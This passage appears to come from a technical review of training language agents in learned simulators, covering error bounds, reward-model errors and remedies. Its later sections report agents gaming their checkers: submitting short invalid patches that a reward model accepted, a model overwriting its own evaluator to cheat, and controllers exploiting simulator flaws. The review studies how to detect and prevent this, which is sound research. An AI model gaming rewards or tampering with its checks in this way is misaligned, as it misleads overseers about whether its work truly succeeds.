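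The Qwen Team's conclusion that state is the bottleneck rests mainly on the tool-use experiment described earlier. The team added the hidden facts and the control instructions together, so this evidence is also indirect.

Early errors can do the most damage. Suppose the simulator's first directory listing puts `kernS`, the faulty SymPy function from the earlier example, in a file that doesn't exist. To stay consistent, the simulator then has to invent the file's contents, accept edits to it and run tests against it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites this spread of early errors as its reason for including first turns in its benchmark.

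### Unfamiliar actions

The simulators that Li and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's attempts worked less well for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini, for example, solved 97% of TextWorld tasks in the real environment and 100% in the simulator, but only 69% of its simulated attempts worked when replayed in the real environment. For GPT-5, all three figures were 100%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results seem to contradict this. It solved every TextWorld task in the real environment, but only 76% of its simulated attempts succeeded when replayed there. In a second simulator, built on a Llama model, its figure was 93%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell to 58%, so only GPT-4o-mini, the weaker agent, had trouble with both simulators.

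The simulators were more reliable in new surroundings than with new agent behaviour. When Li and colleagues tested their ALFWorld simulators on unseen layouts and room types, agents' success rates stayed close to those in ALFWorld itself. A simulator can apparently learn what opening a drawer does and apply it in another kitchen, but it has little basis for predicting the result of a command that is missing from its training records.

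### When the simulator has the reference patch

SWE-World's transition model receives the developers' fix and an analysis of the bug. Its output could therefore contain hints about the fix, or wrongly report that a different, correct fix failed. Both effects are inferences from the design, because Sun and colleagues did not test the simulator without the developers' fix.

A model with the fix in its input could give the agent a hint through a simulated error message. A real error message shows where a program crashed, which may be far from the line that needs changing. The simulated message might point to that line instead, giving the agent help that no real terminal provides. During evaluation, Sun and colleagues block commands such as `git log`, which could reveal the solution in the repository's history. A simulated error message could reveal the same information during training.

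The search simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* also has the answer in its prompt, along with an instruction not to reveal it. The simulator's reasoning traces include checks that a search result doesn't give the answer away. SWE-World's prompt contains no such instruction. It tells the model to compare the two patches and produce the most realistic output.

Two facts suggest that any hints from the simulator are limited. First, the trained model learned to reproduce real terminal output, which should discourage messages more helpful than real ones. A general model with only a prompt lacks this safeguard. Second, an agent resolved fewer issues with the best simulated feedback than with real feedback, so any hints did not make up for the simulator's errors.

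The second distortion could affect patches that fix the bug in an unusual place. Comparing the agent's patch with the reference saves the model from tracing the code only if both fix the bug in the same way. For `kernS`, the developers' fix might set the missing variable, while the agent's rewrites the function so that it doesn't need the variable. The model then has to trace the code, but it may instead treat the difference as a sign of failure.

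SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter reward model, which also receives the reference patch, rejects 23% of correct patches. Sun and colleagues don't report whether these are mostly the ones that differ from the reference. If they are, training would teach agents to write the fix the developers would have written and avoid equally good alternatives. But in one example, Dockerless, which also receives the reference patch, recognised a correct matplotlib fix that took a different approach. To test this directly, researchers could group patches that pass the real tests by similarity to the reference and compare the rejection rates.

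### How errors add up

Suppose each simulated reply is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $H$ replies in an attempt are right is then $p^H$:

| Accuracy per reply | 5 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 78% | 37% |

This formula overestimates how often agents fail, because they recover from many harmless errors, such as a wrong line number. In TextWorld, 70.6% of replies matched exactly, so by the formula only 18% of five-step attempts would be free of errors. Yet the success rate on replay averaged 92% of the agents' normal success rate.

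In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic. It treats mistakes as isolated, but a mistake stays in the transcript and affects later replies, as it did after the invalid `put` command in Long and colleagues' example. Suppose accuracy is 0.99 per reply until the first mistake and 0.80 afterwards. The chance of a perfect 25-step attempt is still 78%, because the lower accuracy applies only after a mistake. But the average number of wrong replies per attempt rises from 0.25 to 0.78.

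Errors also accumulate in simulators of physical movement. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then used a learned model to predict the outcome of the same actions 1,000 times. The predictions spread further apart as the sequence went on, and the regular hopping pattern faded.

### A bound on the gap between simulated and real success

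A standard argument from reinforcement-learning theory gives a limit that doesn't require independent errors. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and ends with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $S(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat{S}(\pi)$ its average reward in the simulator. For rewards of 0 or 1, these are success rates. Then

$$\left|S(\pi) - \hat{S}(\pi)\right| \le \varepsilon_R + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t$$

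The transition error $\varepsilon_t$ is the average total variation distance at step $t$ between the real and simulated probabilities of the next observation. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the real environment always gives the same reply in a given situation, $\varepsilon_t$ is the average probability that the simulator gives a different one. The reward error $\varepsilon_R$ is the average difference between the predicted and real verdicts. Both averages are over the situations that this policy reaches in the real environment.

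The bound can be proved by replacing real replies with simulated ones, one at a time, from the last to the first. Each replacement changes one step, which the agent reaches through a real history. Because the final reward lies between 0 and 1, the replacement at step $t$ can shift the average reward by at most $\varepsilon_t$. Adding these limits gives the sum, and replacing the real verdict with the predicted one adds $\varepsilon_R$.

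If a task takes 25 steps, the error at each step is 0.02, and every verdict is correct, the bound is 25 × 0.02 = 0.50. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks in the simulator could then succeed on anywhere from 20% to 100% in the real environment. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the error per step could be at most 0.002.

The actual gap is often much smaller than the bound. Total variation counts a harmless rewording as a full error, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter reward model misclassifies 24.6% of test attempts, which would add 0.246 to the bound. But it wrongly rejects almost as many patches as it wrongly accepts, so its predicted pass rate across all test attempts is within one percentage point of the real one.

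Simulated success rates are sometimes much higher or lower than real ones. In the science experiments, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 37% of tasks in the real environment and 50% in the simulator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 66% in the real environment and 46% in the simulator. Ranking these two agents by their simulated success rates would therefore put them in the wrong order.

### Why the bound expires during training

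The bound applies only to the policy that reached the situations where the simulator's error was measured. Training changes the policy, so the agent reaches new situations where the simulator may be less accurate.

Suppose a simulator has an error of 0.02 on common commands and 0.50 on rare ones. If 1% of the agent's commands are rare, the average error is about 0.025 and the 25-step bound is 0.62. If training raises the share of rare commands to 20%, the average error rises to 0.116 and the bound rises to 2.9. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, although the simulator hasn't changed.

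Janner and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on data from one policy, then checking the model's error as further training moved the policy away from its starting point. The error grew with the distance, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Their full method also collects new real data as the policy changes and retrains the model on it. SWE-World's simulator, by contrast, learned from attempts by two strong models, and the agent uses it throughout reinforcement learning. Training can also steer an agent towards simulator errors that earn it a reward, which makes the shift more dangerous than random drift.

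### The bound in DreamGym

Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for DreamGym, in which an agent can earn a reward at every step and later rewards count for less:

$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P$$

Here $J$ is the total reward in the real environment, $\hat{J}$ is the total in the simulator, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 0.96 corresponds to a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 25$ steps.

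With $R_{\max} = 1$, perfect rewards and a transition error of 0.02, this bound is 24, which is useless for a task that ends in success or failure. It is larger than the earlier 0.50 mostly because it allows a reward at every step, which adds a factor of 25, and because a loose inequality in the proof adds a factor of 2. Without these two factors, the result is 0.48.

DreamGym's bound uses the largest errors over all possible states and actions, $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$, while the other bound uses the average error over those a policy reaches. DreamGym's bound therefore holds for every policy, including those that arise later in training. But a single command that the simulator always gets wrong, such as `put`, makes $\varepsilon_P$ equal to 1, and no finite set of tests can prove that the largest error is small. Developers can estimate the average error from a sample of real attempts,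 but they have to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

Chen and colleagues use their bound to show that training in the simulator must also improve the agent in reality if the simulated gain exceeds a penalty for the size of the policy update plus twice the model error. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a gain in success rate can meet this condition only if the largest transition error is below about 0.0004. They write that the reward and transition errors can both be very small in practice, even with little training data. The theorem can't guarantee improvement at realistic error rates, so the best evidence for DreamGym is still its agents' results in the real environments.

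### Short simulated stretches from real states

If errors grow with the length of the simulation, one remedy is to simulate fewer steps at a time. In the method of Janner and colleagues, the agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it reaches. The learned model then starts from a randomly chosen stored state and simulates only $k$ steps with the current policy. The agent trains on many of these short simulations. With $k = 3$ and an error of 0.02 per step, the transition errors add up to 0.06 instead of 0.50.

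Very short stretches have a cost too, because their starting points come from an older policy. Longer stretches let the current policy move on to situations that it would reach itself. Janner and colleagues bound the combined loss, which simplifies to

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error per step under the current policy. Adding one more simulated step lowers the first term in the brackets by $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\varepsilon_m$. It is therefore worthwhile as long as

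$$\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$$

With $\gamma = 0.96$, a model error of 0.02 and a policy change of 0.03, the best rollout length is 10 steps. If the policy change is 0.02 or less, the best length is zero, which means using only real data. An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error grows by twice the policy change, and under that assumption the best length is always zero. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how its error grows in practice.

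In experiments with the hopping robot, the best schedule increased the length of predicted stretches from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping stretches at a single step retained much of the benefit. Stretches of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a learned model achieved in 3 million.

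It's less clear how well this would work for language agents. The robots get a reward at every step, but a software agent gets one only at the end, so a three-step stretch in the middle of a repair produces no reward. The robot experiments solve this by training a second network to estimate future reward. PPO does something similar, but GRPO has no such estimate. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an agent trained to look ahead too little will, in the extreme case, learn to choose whatever looks best immediately and ignore the consequences.

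The method also needs real states to start from. A simulator that works from a transcript can resume any recorded attempt, but SWE-World also needs the files as they were at that step. These are easy to restore from saved copies of a repository, but restoring an earlier state of a live website may be impossible.

Li and colleagues tested something close to a one-step simulation on WebShop, where buying a product ends the task. Before the agent buys, a simulator continues from the real history and predicts whether the purchase would succeed. If it predicts failure, the agent keeps shopping. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks per task, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and lead it into less familiar behaviour. Even one-step simulations can therefore shift an agent's behaviour if there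 are enough of them.

Fixing the length of simulated stretches is also crude, since a simulator may predict file listings perfectly but test results badly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length to an estimate of where the model is reliable. A text simulator would need a reliability estimate that falls when it generates a file that doesn't exist, even though the text looks normal.

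In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write a short summary of what it expects instead of generating every token of a future trajectory. They argue that generating every token spends effort on syntax and lets errors compound. Part of the reward depends on whether keywords from the summary appear in the real execution. The summary can help an agent plan, but it can't replace a terminal, because the agent still needs the actual output.

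### Real files, retrieved examples and fuller descriptions

Running file operations for real reduces the number of steps the simulator can get wrong. In the earlier example of a 40-step repair attempt, 28 steps read or edit files and 12 run code. If every simulated step had an error of 0.02, simulating all 40 would give an error bound of 0.80, while simulating only the 12 would give 0.24. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the steps that run code are the hardest to predict.

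Retrieving similar past steps, as DreamGym does, gives the simulator real facts to copy, but those facts come from other situations. One lamp's price is a reasonable guess for the price of a similar lamp, but the contents of one source file are little help in predicting the bug in another. Ashok and colleagues found in TextWorld that retrieval can also make the simulator's text more realistic without helping the agent.

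Giving the simulator a fuller starting state supplies the missing facts, but someone has to collect them. For ALFWorld, they fit in a short description of the rooms and objects. A large repository doesn't fit in a prompt, and the Qwen Team's summaries of hidden state required successful attempts in the real environment. A simulator given more hidden information can also leak more of it to the agent.

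None of these remedies covers unfamiliar actions, which require more varied training records. Chen and colleagues included attempts with randomly chosen actions in DreamGym's training data for all three environments. This should expose the simulator to mistakes that a competent agent rarely makes. However, training in DreamGym still did not match training in the real environment on ALFWorld, and random actions are unlikely to include the specific strange commands that an agent learns during training.

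## How do agents come to exploit a simulator's mistakes?

An agent exploits a simulator when it learns to get simulated reward from the simulator's errors instead of from doing the task. The agent must be able to trigger an error, and doing so must yield more simulated reward than doing the task, so a high error rate alone doesn't lead to exploitation.

### Random errors slow learning down

Suppose a reward model passes correct work with probability $t$ and wrong work with probability $f$, whatever the work looks like. For an agent with a true success rate of $S$, the average predicted reward is

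$$\bar{r} = tS + f(1-S) = f + (t-f)\,S$$

SWE-World's 32-billion-parameter reward model has a $t$ of about 0.77 and an $f$ of about 0.27, so the average reward is $0.27 + 0.50\,S$. If real success rises from 30% to 40%, the average reward rises from 0.42 to 0.47. The constant 0.27 drops out of training because the algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same issue. A better agent still gets a higher average reward, but the factor 0.50 halves every difference in real success, so detecting a given improvement takes roughly four times as many attempts.

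*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics. When errors are random, the direction of learning depends on Youden's $J$, which is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers ($t$) minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones ($f$). The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts slower learning if $J$ is positive, aimless drift if it is zero and decline if it is negative. Experimental results mostly match these predictions. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

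A Llama model in the same study was an exception to the rule, collapsing with only 30% of the rewards reversed. The kind of error also matters. Rad and colleagues compared code-writing models trained with two checkers that both had a $J$ of 0.3. The model trained with the checker that mostly rejected correct programs scored 16.0, and the one trained with the checker that mostly accepted wrong programs scored 14.6. Training with an error-free checker gave a score of 20.8.

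### Some errors pay better than honest work

Real reward models don't treat all wrong patches alike. In the `kernS` example, an agent could catch the error and return the user's input unchanged. The crash disappears, but the function no longer does its job, so the hidden test fails. Imagine that the reward model passes this kind of patch 60% of the time, and that the agent's honest attempts really succeed 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.42 on average and the trick earns 0.60, so training makes the trick more common:

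| Share of attempts using the trick | Predicted reward | True success rate | Share of wrong patches passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 15% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.58 | 3% | 58% |

The reward model is the same in all three rows. Testing its accuracy before training would give the figures in the first row, where the trick is too rare to affect the average.

A trick that passes with probability $h$ pays whenever

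$$h > f + (t-f)\,S$$

With SWE-World's error rates, $h$ has to exceed 0.67 for an agent that solves 80% of its issues, but only 0.32 for one that solves 10%. An exploit therefore outscores honest work most easily when the agent is weak or the issues are hard. Gupta and Joshi describe the same pattern in agents that can tamper with their own checker, where tampering succeeds most readily when honest reward is scarce.

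The agent also has to find the trick by chance before training can reinforce it. SWE-World samples 128 attempts per update, so a trick with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt turns up about once per update, while one with a one-in-a-million chance will probably never turn up.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because honest answers earned more reward. The damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training, and neither the overall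 error rate nor $J$ predicted the damage.

Agents may not find natural flaws as easily as they find planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model against programming tests that wrongly accept some programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate problems stayed within 0.2 points of the accuracy from a run with repaired tests. The model did not come to rely on the errors more over 800 steps. An error that favours certain wrong answers is a risk, but a model doesn't always learn to exploit it during training.

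### Wrong observations can mislead training too

The formula above concerns verdicts, but an agent can also profit from a false observation, even if the final judgement is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a transition model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, a model is nearly always exploitable unless its ranking of all policies exactly matches their true ranking. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, and low prediction error doesn't rule out a wrong ranking.

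It does limit how badly wrong the ranking can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted outcomes of any action, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as the horizon is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

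For $\varepsilon = 1$, the value of one fully rewarded step, this simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.02 allows a horizon of about 8 steps, and a 25-step horizon requires an error below about 0.0017. As with DreamGym's bound, a single command that the simulator always gets wrong makes the guarantee useless. However, the theorem proves only that wrongly ranked policies exist, and training may never reach them.

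### A game in which the monsters stop shooting

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which learned to dodge fireballs in a simulated video game, found two tricks that work in the simulator but not in the actual game. In some simulated games, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish.

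Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted the randomness of the predictions with a temperature setting and trained a controller at each of five values. Each score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the actual game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful for the actual game. More randomness in the simulator makes a trick that exploits its mistakes unreliable, because the same movement no longer has the same result each time. Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the controller learns less, as in the last row.

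The failure at the lowest temperature was different. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need to exploit the simulator's mistakes or learn to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber also gave the controller access to the prediction network's internal state, which made the simulator easier to manipulate. A language agent normally gets only the simulator's text.

### Short patches in SWE-World

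Sun and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning runs for their software agent. In the main run, the reward model wrote a reasoning trace before its verdict. The predicted reward rose steadily, and the agent gradually needed fewer turns. In the other run, the reward model gave its verdict without reasoning, and the agent's attempts abruptly became much shorter after about step 20. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model marked as correct. If each step is one update, the agent learned to do this within about 2,560 attempts.

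The reward model's low accuracy may explain why the agent exploited its mistakes instead of doing honest work. In the earlier test with 4,000 training examples, the reward model without reasoning had a $J$ of only about 0.12. The version in the collapsed run may have been somewhat better, since more training data was available.

Suppose a careful repair works half the time and a hasty one works 10% of the time. If the reward model's errors are random and its $J$ is 0.12, the careful repair's average reward is only 0.05 higher. The hasty repair gets the higher average reward if the model passes wrong hasty patches 6 percentage points more often than other wrong patches. With the final reasoning model's $J$ of 0.50, the careful repair's advantage is 0.20, and a much larger bias is needed to cancel it.

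The halved reward for unsubmitted attempts also gives agents a small incentive to finish quickly, because an agent that works slowly may run out of turns before submitting. This may partly explain the gentle decline in the main run, which Sun and colleagues attribute to efficiency.

The published curves track predicted reward and the number of turns, so they show when the agent's behaviour changed but not how far its real resolve rate fell. There is only one run of each kind, so the contrast could partly reflect chance. Still, the pattern resembles results from training on mathematics problems. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judged answers right or wrong, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

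### A simulated customer who is too predictable

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for jobs such as customer service. The agent still found something to exploit, even though its success was checked exactly. Each task runs on a real database whose rules reject forbidden changes. Success means that the final database matches the target, so polite or confident wording can't earn a reward. Only the customer is simulated, by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

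To test the effect of a predictable simulated customer, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice, once with the customer's sampling temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, first with the same DeepSeek customer and then with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with DeepSeek as the customer, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

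Zeng, Lu and colleagues think that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. It may instead have simply adapted to one customer's way of talking, which would also fit the curves. Either way, it got worse at dealing with a different customer. The tests used two language models and no people, so they don't show which agent would serve real customers better.

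This result is relevant to SWE-World, whose transition and reward models both run at a temperature of 0 during reinforcement learning. An edit that once produces a false success message will produce it every time the same situation recurs. Sun and colleagues did not compare temperatures. One reason to keep the temperature low in software is that a real test run mostly gives the same result each time, and a simulator that changes its answer at random teaches the agent that tests are unreliable.

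### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers knew this problem from chatbots before anyone trained agents in text simulators. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would be slow, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model while training a language model to score well on the proxy.

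The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and this moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from a KL divergence of 7 to one of 20.

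*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for the stretch after the peak, where the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. It notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. More training data for the reward model also helps, but Gao and colleagues did not derive a law for how much it helps.

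No comparable curve exists for a software agent in a learned simulator. Exploitation may also look different with pass/fail verdicts than with graded preferences, because an agent that finds a single loophole can get the maximum reward at once. SWE-World's sudden collapse looks more like this kind of failure, while *LOGIGEN*'s retail scores more closely follow the smooth decline seen with graded preferences.

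### Signs that an agent is exploiting the simulator

The most direct sign is a widening gap between predicted and real success on the same attempts. The formula for random errors makes this check more precise, because developers can turn it around to estimate what the real success rate should be:

$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - f}{t - f}$$

With SWE-World's error rates, a rise in average predicted reward from 0.52 to 0.62 implies that the real success rate rose from 50% to 70%. If only 52% of a sample of attempts succeed in real containers, the agent has probably found errors that raise its predicted reward. An average above 0.77 is suspicious even without real tests, because a perfect agent would average only 0.77 if the errors were random. The agent could be exploiting errors, or its correct patches could have become easier to recognise. Running a sample of attempts in real containers would show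 which explanation is right.

The sample has to come from the current agent, because a checker that is accurate on old answers may still make errors that the agent has since learned to trigger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. A single good result halfway through doesn't rule out cheating later. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator tried to cheat, failed, went back to honest attempts, and later cheated successfully. By the end, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts.

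Monitoring for a sudden drop in length is easy and would have revealed the collapse in SWE-World. But length also fell in the healthy run, where the agent became more efficient, and many exploits don't reduce length. A related sign is that the agent's answers become similar. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's outputs eventually consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to approve.

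*LOGIGEN* also tests the agent with a different simulator. Scores with the original simulated customer did not reveal the exploitation, but scores fell when GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. If the agent exploits a flaw that both simulators share, both scores will stay high.

Reading agents' attempts does not reliably reveal cheating. Deshpande and colleagues asked language models to spot cheating in artificial examples of coding agents' attempts. Comparing ten attempts at a time raised the models' F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, but the score stayed between 0 and 0.4 for cheats that depended on the meaning of the code.

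### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tested only one of these remedies, having the reward model reason before its verdict, on a software agent in a learned simulator, in the two SWE-World runs. Reasoning also made the reward model much more accurate, so an equally accurate model that didn't reason might have been just as stable.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that in open-ended writing, agents exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Agents trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. In mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that simple patterns fooled verifiers up to 78% of the time when the verifiers wrote out a judgement, while verifiers that only output a score held up well. A reasoning trace gives an agent more text to influence. SWE-World limits this influence by leaving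 the agent's remarks out of the reward model's input, though the input still includes comments inside the patch.

Two very different experiments, the fireball game and *LOGIGEN*, support making the simulator more varied, though both changed only the temperature. In the fireball game, Ha and Schmidhuber could pick the best temperature only because they had the actual game to test in. Zeng, Lu and colleagues suggest going further by having several language models play the customers and giving the customers different personalities. A similar idea for reward models is to combine several, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli studied nine leading language models as judges and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

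A stricter output format can also help when an agent reaches situations that the simulator's training records don't cover. Li and colleagues report in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that simulators of screens are more stable when their predictions must be, for example, HTML that a browser can display. This requirement rules out impossible screens, but the simulator can still produce a false success message in valid HTML.

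Executable checks remove whole classes of exploits with little compute. Python can check a patch for syntax errors without any of the project's libraries, so SWE-World's sandbox could reject patches that don't parse before they reach the reward model. This would stop the short, invalid patches only if they contained syntax errors. *LOGIGEN*'s database check covered the whole outcome, but agents could still exploit the simulated customer.

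Real tests also accept some wrong solutions. In an audit by Rajan, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Such flaws can be fixed. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, stricter graders for tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success.

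Developers can also mix occasional correct verdicts into training, as Egashira and colleagues did with their planted flaws. When they used a correct checker at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued permanently was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. If software agents behave similarly, a few real test runs would be better for detecting exploitation than for stopping it.

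Patching known exploits can also leave others open. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on the exact tokens that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false passes, but a new search found other tokens that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Early stopping needs no change to the simulator. In *LOGIGEN*, stopping at step 600 would have kept most of the retail skill that the agent later lost, and in SWE-World, stopping before step 20 would have avoided the collapse. Both points are obvious only in hindsight because the training reward keeps rising, so developers need real results or an independent simulator to find when the agent's real performance peaks. Stopping also gives up whatever the agent could still have learned. It would not have helped in the fireball game at the lowest temperature, because the controller never met a fireball to dodge.

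## When is real execution still needed?

SWE-World, DreamGym, Simia and *Qwen-AgentWorld* all use tests outside the simulator to measure the gains they report from simulated training. If Sun and colleagues had graded SWE-World's agents with their own reward model, the agent that learned to submit short, invalid patches might have looked like the best.

Real runs are also needed earlier, to supply the simulator's training records and to refresh them when a library changes or a new agent behaves differently. A few more are needed during training to check for a gap between predicted and real success. Twenty SWE-World updates include 2,560 attempts. Running 100 of these in containers, about 4%, would usually measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slight loss of skill.

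Two methods from 2026 use a few real runs to correct the predictions during training. Both train agents to do machine-learning research, where testing one idea can occupy a GPU for minutes or hours.

### Rescaling the predicted scores

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar et al., 2026) presents a method called WMRL (World Model RL). The agent writes programs for old contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Its reward is the percentile the program would reach on the contest's leaderboard, from 0 to 1. Getting a real score takes up to 20 minutes in a sandbox with its own GPU. Instead, WMRL has a language model predict the result from the task and the program. This predictor is a frozen copy of the model the agent started from, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, so the agent can't be gaining knowledge from a stronger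 model.

The predicted score of an attempt $\tau$ has three parts:

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here $r$ is the real score, $b$ is a systematic error and $\xi$ is random noise that averages to zero. At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at each of eight tasks. For at least one task per step, all eight attempts also run for real. These runs supply pairs of predicted and real scores, to which WMRL fits a curve that never slopes downwards:

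$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_j \big(f(\hat{r}_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

Suppose three attempts have predicted scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and real scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The best non-decreasing curve passes through 0.1 for the lowest prediction and 0.25 for the other two, so a later prediction of 0.7 is corrected to 0.25. In practice, WMRL first fits the curve after collecting 200 pairs of predicted and real scores, then refits it after every 64 new pairs, although the method is described as refitting at every step. With one real group per step, the first curve appears after 25 steps and a new one every eight steps after that.

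WMRL also gives the groups with real scores more weight in each update. Groups with predicted scores have a weight of 1, and real ones have a weight of

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat{\eta}^2}{\hat{\eta}^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

where $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the squared error that remains after rescaling and $\hat{\eta}^2_{\text{cal}}$ is its value at the end of a warm-up phase. If the error stays at that value, $\rho$ is 2, and one real group among eight carries 2/9, or 22%, of the total weight. According to Yang and colleagues, a bad predictor makes training fall back towards ordinary reinforcement learning on real scores. However, they cap $\rho$ at 4, so a single real group can never carry more than 4/11, or 36%.

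The table gives average leaderboard percentiles on contests that the agents had not trained on, 14 from MLE-Dojo and 60 from DSBench.

| Rewards in training | GPU-hours, 4B / 9B | MLE-Dojo, 4B / 9B | DSBench, 4B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 / 9.6 | 17.1 / 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
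| Both, uncorrected | not given | 13.5 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 29.5 |
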